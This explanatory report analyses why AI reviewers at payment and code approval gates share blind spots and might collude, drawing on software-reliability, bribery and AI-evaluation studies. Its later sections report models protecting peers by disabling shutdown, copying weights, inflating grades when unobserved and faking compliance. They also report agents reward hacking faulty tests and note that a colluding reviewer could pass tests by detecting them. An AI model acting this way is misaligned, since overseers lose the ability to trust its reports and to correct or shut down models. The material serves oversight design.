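Quorums, lotteries and hidden draws all depend on reviewers having different weaknesses. In the worked example, an attacker who faced a two-of-three rule had to study three reviewers separately, which cut the best return from 30 to 5.2. If studying one reviewer is enough to fool all three at once, the attacker spends 10, succeeds 40% of the time and expects a return of 30 again, as if the company had only one reviewer. A random draw from the three also gives the attacker 30, because it no longer matters which reviewer is drawn.

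Correlated failure means several reviewers make the same mistake more often than chance would predict. It affects good payments as well as fraudulent ones. If all three reviewers wrongly refuse the same 1% of good payments, the two-of-three rule also refuses that 1%, instead of the 0.03% it would refuse if their mistakes were independent. The company then pays for three reviews but gets the same result as it would from one.

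### Why separate work can fail together

Engineers first studied this problem in software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the finished versions vote on each answer. Designers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work isn't enough. They gave every input a difficulty, which is the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If a company picks two programmers at random, the chance that both their programs fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this comes to

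chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so the programs fail independently only in that case. Otherwise, they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers have never met.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose seven in eight frauds are easy, and every reviewer refuses them. The eighth is hard, and each reviewer approves it 40% of the time. A reviewer then approves 5% of frauds on average, like the unstudied reviewer in the worked example. Two reviewers both approve 0.4² / 8 = 2% of frauds, which is eight times the 0.05² = 0.25% they would both approve if they were independent. Three reviewers all approve 0.8% of frauds, 64 times the rate under independence.

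An attacker who learns which frauds are hard will send only those, and each reviewer will approve 40% of them. What the attacker learns from one reviewer also applies to the others, so studying them costs 10 in total, not 10 each. The table shows the attacker's best return in this case and in the two extremes.

| Approvals required | Separate weaknesses | Same hard cases | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
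| One of one | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Two of three | 5.2 | 25.2 | 30 |
| Two of two | 0.25 | 6 | 30 |
| Three of three | 0.01 | 0.8 | 30 |

If the reviewers find the same cases hard, the two-of-three rule loses most of its strength, because attackers no longer have to study three reviewers separately. A unanimity rule holds up much better, since the reviewers still reach separate verdicts on each hard fraud, but no voting rule helps if their verdicts are identical.

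In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers wanted a system that failed less than once in a billion. Five versions would have been enough if their failures were independent, but it took seventeen when the inputs varied plausibly in difficulty. Extra versions may not help even when the average failure rate is low, because most programs may fail on the same few inputs, and majority voting makes the system more likely to fail on those.

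### Making reviewers differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes teams that are free to work as they like. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that have to use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this forced diversity.

When two teams use different methods, an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. The chance that both fail is then the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be negative. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that requiring different methods (forced diversity) can therefore make joint failure less likely than if the teams failed independently, at least in theory.

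In the lottery example, each reviewer is good at catching the fraud that the other tends to miss, so both approve the same fraud less often than they would if their mistakes were independent. If the two kinds of fraud are equally common, each reviewer approves 22.5% of frauds on average. With independent mistakes, both would approve about 5.1% of frauds, but they both approve only 2%.

It is hard to find two AI reviewers that make different mistakes. Littlewood and Miller showed that using different methods makes joint failures less likely, but they found no simple rule for choosing the best mix in two-of-three systems. Models from three suppliers may not differ much either, since the suppliers may have trained them in similar ways on similar text.

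### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes simulated radar points, checks them against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

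The students worked alone from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another version that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results was wrong.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

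The students are unlikely to have copied each other, because each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved students from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, and forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest.

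Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the programs were too small, the testing was too light, and the student programmers had followed no set development process. In a UCLA study with stricter rules, the teams had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

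Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The stricter UCLA study had not published an analysis of joint failures. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. A stricter process may well remove more shared faults, but the critics had no measurements showing that it does.

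Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. The programs' failure counts imply that the improvement would have been more than 600 times if they had failed independently. Knight and Leveson said that designers shouldn't assume independence when they calculate the reliability of N-version programming, but they never said the method was useless.

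### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

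Using a different agent system reduced shared failures only modestly. Among programs that failed on at least one input, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55%).

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

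Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three programs vote. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million, and the groups averaged 131. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages overstate how much voting helped, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The other two members of a group could outvote that program, but voting did little against the shared mistake. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, and those groups averaged about 416 failures each, roughly as many as an ordinary faulty program.

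These percentages don't carry over to an approval gate, because writing a geometry program is a different task from reviewing a payment. But the experiment used fairly recent models from several companies that a buyer might choose reviewers from, and those models often had the same blind spot.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Two larger studies measured shared errors in models' answers to questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models picked the same wrong answer. The data came from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by the company Hugging Face.

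| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A company would have gained almost no variety by using those two models as reviewers.

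Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. At an approval gate, the only way to be wrong about a fraudulent payment is to approve it, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree. A company needs to know how often both are wrong about the same payment, which the measure leaves out.

Kim and colleagues' other test is closer to a reviewer's job. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers counted differences from human ratings as errors. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an unusual human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

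They then simulated 20 firms that each used a different model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably bad matches, but a good applicant whom one model underrates would probably do badly with many of the others too. The equivalent at a payment gate is an honest supplier whose invoices every reviewer refuses.

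Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Their score is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The score is 0 for independent models and higher for models that make more of the same mistakes. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

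Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike. Harder questions explained little of this trend. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which include the models used as reviewers.

A reviewer can share mistakes with the agent as well as with other reviewers. In another of their tests, nine models, working without an answer key, marked the answers of 39 models. One large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model got 51% right on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers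 adjusted for accuracy. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as right, so the higher marks needn't be favouritism.

Both studies used models that are now well over a year old. Today's reviewers are more alike than those models were if the trend has continued, which neither study can show. Goel and colleagues also warn that they did not establish what causes the correlations they found.

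### Different models

Choosing models from different suppliers is the easiest way to vary a panel of reviewers, but these studies give reason to expect only a modest benefit. It protects a company against one unusually bad reviewer, as voting did in Ron and colleagues' study. None of the studies justifies multiplying the reviewers' miss rates together to estimate how often the whole panel will miss something.

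A company also should not accept a much weaker reviewer just because it is different. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, firms did best with the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection of models but also more accurate.

A company can measure how much its reviewers' mistakes overlap. Suppose it gives two reviewers 1,000 test frauds and each approves 5%. If their mistakes are independent, there should be two or three frauds that both approve. If they share hard cases as in the earlier example, there will be about 20. The test frauds should include some from people trying to fool the reviewers.

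Proving that three reviewers are independent is much harder. If each misses 5% of frauds and their errors are independent, all three should approve the same fraud only once in 8,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, the company would need to run about 24,000 test frauds with no joint approvals. Butler and Finelli describe the same problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, for systems that must fail far less often. They conclude that experiments can't establish independence for such systems and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak.

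### Different evidence

Reviewers who read the same false document can all be wrong without sharing any weakness in judgement, as the signers at Bybit were. Engineers guard against this with functional diversity, which *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes as building subsystems that differ as much as possible in their inputs and principles of action. For instance, an aircraft may carry instruments that estimate its speed in physically different ways, so that a fault that makes one instrument inaccurate will often leave the others unaffected.

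The case for varied evidence is stronger than the case for varied models. The three reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested came from different companies, but all approved most of the unauthorised actions, largely because nobody had told them the rule. A fourth model without the rule would probably have done the same. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports a test of payment approval with small open models. At equal safety, a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes.

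Two records are independent only if the same person can't falsify both. A thief who has taken over a supplier's account may control both the invoice and the supplier's online portal, so the company's own delivery record would be a better second source.

Reviewers usually share their instructions too. Ron and colleagues traced some of the failures they found to ambiguous wording about angles in the specification, which every agent had read. Reviewers that work from one policy file can all misread the same sentence in the same way, so a company may gain more by clarifying the policy than by adding another reviewer. Boeing made a similar choice for its 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it decided against separately written versions of the software because its software engineers would have talked less with its system engineers, and those conversations help catch mistakes in the requirements.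 Airbus used different versions on several of its aircraft.

### Different kinds of checker

A fixed rule can compare the bank account on an invoice with the one on file. It doesn't interpret the text of the request, so clever wording can't change the result. Chrome's built-in list, which exposed DigiNotar's false Google certificate, worked this way. But a rule catches only what its author thought of. Comparing bank accounts would miss a false invoice from a supplier whose account was already on file, and it would fail if a thief had changed the file.

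Anthropic's study with paid testers suggests that people also tend to miss what a model misses, at least when they are clicking through prompts. The testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 out of 116). If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands apparently looked harmless to both, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when some cases are harder than others. A person might do better with more time, or with information that auto mode lacked, such as what they could learn by phoning the supplier.

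The company also has to let a different kind of checker block payments on its own. Suppose it adds a fixed rule to two reviewing models and requires two approvals out of three. If the models reach identical verdicts, they can outvote the rule, and the attacker expects 30 again. If the rule has a veto, the payment must also satisfy the rule, however many models approve it.

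## Would a reviewing model side with the agent it reviews?

Two reviewers with the same blind spot will both approve a fraud because neither recognises it. A reviewer might also collude with the agent it should be checking, by recognising a fraud and approving it anyway. Better evidence and clearer rules would do little to prevent collusion, because the reviewer would already know enough to refuse.

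### Three explanations for one approval

Suppose a reviewing model approves a fraudulent payment requested by an agent built on the same model. The company's log looks the same whether the reviewer missed the fraud because both models have the same blind spot, gave the request the benefit of the doubt because the wording resembled its own, or colluded with the agent.

The company can learn more by submitting the same payment again, reworded and under another agent's name. A reviewer with a blind spot will probably approve it again, while a reviewer that favours work like its own will be more likely to refuse. A colluding reviewer may also refuse, so the company would need further evidence, such as the reviewer calling the payment fraudulent when asked about it in another setting.

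Even that sign can mislead, because a reviewer that notices a danger but still approves the action may have misjudged what the user agreed to rather than sided with the agent, as in most of the Anthropic misses described earlier.

### The supervisor who can be bought

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; final version 1986) set out the standard economic theory of collusion. In it, an employer hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker could do more, and can hide it but not invent it. The worker would lose money if the employer saw the evidence, and so offers to pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the employer has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker's bribe.

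In the fraudulent payment example, suppose the reviewer is a human official who has spotted the fraud. The attacker gains 100 if the official approves and nothing otherwise, so would offer up to 100. The company could promise the official 100 for every fraud reported. It could also combine a smaller reward with a penalty for officials who knowingly approve fraud:

reward + chance of discovery × penalty ≥ largest bribe

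If later audits would catch 20% of such approvals and the penalty is worth 300, the expected penalty is 60, so a reward of 40 is enough. But a reward can backfire if officials can invent evidence, which Tirole's supervisor can't do. Officials who earn 40 for every fraud they report have a reason to refuse legitimate payments.

The theory also suggests that requiring a second official should help. Suppose the company offers no reward, and each official would demand 60 to risk the penalty. An attacker can afford to bribe one official, but bribing two would cost 120, which is more than the fraud is worth.

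A worker might instead pay the supervisor in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) found in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* that the employer can ignore this possibility when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. An AI reviewer probably meets that condition, since reading one more request costs little.

Tirole assumes that the worker and the supervisor keep their bargain. Real bribers can't go to court if an official takes the money and does nothing, so they depend on trust. Experiments can test how a second official affects that trust.

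### Does a second official reduce bribery?

Many anti-corruption guides recommend a two-person rule, or "four-eyes principle". *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich.

In each of ten rounds, a player could send an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted it then decided whether to return the favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units, but cost the official 4 and outsiders 24. In half the sessions, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed, they voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that failed too, the honest choice was the default, so either official could block the favour.

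If officials had decided independently, adding a second one could not have increased corruption. It increased sharply.

| Officials deciding | Corrupt deals completed | Average bribe (units) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 3.2 |
| Two, sharing the bribe | 42% | 4.2 |
| Two, each receiving the full amount | 47% | 3.6 |

The veto often failed to stop a bribe, even when the two officials disagreed at first. In those cases, 53% of deals went through when the officials shared the bribe, and 73% when each received the full amount. More than half of the 132 statements they exchanged were about getting more money out of the briber over time, while about 12% mentioned the harm to others.

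*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found more corruption among groups than among individuals in both China and Germany, except among German women.

In other experiments, adding a second person sometimes reduced bribery. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch required two people on the briber's side to agree before offering a bribe. This made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. In another experiment, a second official reduced corruption by making bribers less certain of success. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe the official would accept, much as studying a reviewer helps the attacker in the worked example.

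*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) suggests that communication explains the disagreement, because the studies by Schickora and by Frank and colleagues let participants talk, while Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch did not. Horten tested this with 177 people at the University of Passau. A bribe succeeded only if both officials accepted it, and in half of the groups the officials could chat for 30 seconds first.

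Chatting made the two officials much more likely to make the same choice, but it hardly changed how often each accepted a bribe, which was 50% without chat and 52% with it. Both accepted in 25% of cases without chat and 41% with it. If they had decided independently, both would have accepted in 25% of cases without chat (0.5 × 0.5) and only 27% with it.

This was a student's seminar paper, and the participants played for snacks and drinks, so it's weak evidence by itself. But it fits the hospital study, in which the second nurse rarely worked independently, and it gives a company another reason to keep its AI reviewers from conferring before they vote.

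### What could stand in for a bribe?

A reviewing model has no use for money, and one without memory can't expect a later favour. But people have other reasons to favour each other. *Friend or Foe*, a study of social ties in bribery, distinguishes bribe-based corruption from tie-based corruption, in which an official gains partly from the satisfaction of helping somebody.

Tie-based corruption seems the closer parallel for AI. A reviewing model might side with the agent without being offered anything, because it has acquired a tendency to protect other models or shares the agent's hidden aim.

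Training could also accidentally create something like a bribe. If a developer scored an agent and its reviewer together on how many tasks they finished, the reviewer would get a better score by approving more. A developer can avoid this by scoring the reviewer only on whether its verdicts are right.

In Tirole's analysis, an employer can outbid a worker who tries to bribe the supervisor, but a company has no bonus to offer a reviewing model that prefers to help the agent. The developer can try to train that preference away, and can also test the reviewer on thousands of planted frauds, a test no employer could run on a human official. However, training can reward honest verdicts only where the developer knows which verdicts are honest.

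### Cheating that spreads between agents

If models tend to go along with each other's misconduct, a reviewer might do so too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on how cheating spreads among them. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which their instructions forbade.

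When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without a label showing whether it had passed. In these networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

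These agents were all workers, not reviewers. In most of the experiments, the gate was a simple program that accepted any code that passed the visible tests. One experiment replaced it with a reviewing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also the model doing the work. Luna had copied cheats readily as a worker, but as a reviewer it approved only 1 of 172. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, but this is still good evidence that a model doesn't automatically side with copies of itself. The cheats broke an explicit rule, though, and a reviewer might be more lenient where the rules are vague.

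The results matter more for what happens after a false approval. Suppose 100 agents share a record and behave as Vaid's did. About 4 would cheat if the record were honest, and about 94 if it contained an accepted cheat. A reviewer that misses 5% of cheats would wrongly approve about 0.2 in the first case and nearly 5 in the second. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Even when the reviewing model had rejected a cheat, 34% of the workers who saw it cheated. A company should therefore keep rejected work out of the shared record where it can, although Vaid did not test whether this would stop the spread.

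The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, because researchers whom Vaid cites found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5.

### Favour towards similar work

Models already review a lot of code written by other models. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing on the rest.

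Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 public pull requests written and reviewed by AI products. In 208,145 of them, the same product did both. They compared how many comments four products left on their own code and on other products' code. Two of the four were Devin, an autonomous coding agent, and Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant.

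| Reviewer | Average comments on other products' code | Average comments on its own product's code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Three of the four products left 58% to 65% more comments on their own code, though one might expect fewer if they went easy on it. Codex showed practically no difference. This doesn't show that the products were stricter with themselves. A minority of pull requests with very many comments accounts for most of the gap, and the two groups of pull requests may differ in size, programming language and type of project. A reviewer can also leave ten comments and then approve. The comparison can't show how a model treats its own work, because it is between products, and one product may run several models.

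Research on models as judges gives more reason for concern. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own text. Goel and colleagues found that model judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, though shared errors may explain part of that.

Judges in such studies usually rate answers, where a slight preference can change a score. A reviewer at an approval gate must approve or reject, so a slight preference will matter mainly in borderline cases. Suppose the preference raises the reviewer's chance of approving an unprepared fraud from 5% to 8%. An attacker who hijacks an agent built on the reviewer's model would then have an expected return of 8 instead of 5. The company would want to prevent this, but a reviewer whose weaknesses the attacker has learned is a much bigger problem.

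This kind of favouritism is also fairly easy to reduce. Claude Code's classifier doesn't read the agent's prose, which removes much of the text that might let it recognise a model like itself. Using a reviewer from another company should help too, although models from different companies can still resemble each other.

### Models that protect other models

The evidence closest to collusion comes from researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests in which eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, could act to protect another model. All eight did so in some form. They introduced deliberate errors into their work, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply, and copied another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another location.

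In one kind of test, a model had to grade other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some graders inflated the scores of weak performers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. Some changed the scores only when they thought nobody was watching. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune that the prompt had not mentioned protecting other models.

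A grader that knowingly gives a false score to help the model it is grading acts much like a colluding reviewer. Nobody bribed it, so Tirole's remedy of paying the reviewer more than the bribe would not have worked.

But these situations were staged. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. The models may have treated such scenarios partly as fiction, or followed familiar stories about machines that resist shutdown. The tests also made the other model's survival depend on the outcome. A reviewer deciding whether to pay an invoice normally has no reason to think that refusing will shut anything down.

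A company could accidentally give the reviewer a reason to side with the agent. If it withdraws an agent after a certain number of refusals and tells the reviewer so, the reviewer knows that each refusal brings the agent closer to withdrawal. The reviewer doesn't need this information to judge a payment, so the company should leave it out.

### What collusion would cost

The table gives a scheming agent's expected gain from the fraudulent payment under three assumptions: the agent has learned every reviewer's weaknesses through its ordinary work, a colluding reviewer always approves, and the honest reviewers have separate weaknesses that one request can exploit.

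| Approval rule | No reviewer colludes | One colludes | All collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reviewer | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| One drawn at random from three | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Two of three | 35.2 | 64 | 100 |
| Three of three | 6.4 | 16 | 100 |

Requiring all three reviewers to approve works well against a single colluding reviewer, because the agent still has to fool the other two. It gives no protection if all three collude, which is more plausible if they come from the same developer.

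Even a small risk of this kind matters more to a company with a strong quorum than to one with a single reviewer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the reviewers would collude with the agent and a 90% chance that none would. The agent's expected gain rises from 40 to 46 with one reviewer, but from 6.4 to about 15.8 with three reviewers who must all approve. The company with the quorum is still better off, but it has lost much more of its protection.

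### Is it happening?

None of these studies found a deployed reviewer knowingly approving a harmful action to help an agent. Vaid cites some evidence against such siding, from a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported another agent's cheating to the group, though they had no way to stop it.

But Vaid also cites work by Shi, Zhang and Yang on collusion that emerges between agents over long interactions. Such collusion would develop more easily if the reviewer remembered the agents it dealt with.

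Collusion would also be hard to notice. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of requests, so one corrupt approval would look like hundreds of legitimate ones. A company could test for favouritism by submitting 1,000 test frauds twice, once under the name of an agent from the reviewer's family and once under another name. If the reviewer approved 8% of the frauds under one name and 5% under the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

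This test would be much less reliable against deliberate collusion, because a reviewer could pass by behaving honestly when it detects a test. Some graders in the peer-preservation study behaved this way. The company would have to mix its test frauds with real requests, make them hard to tell apart, and use ordinary code to block the payment if the reviewer approved a test fraud.
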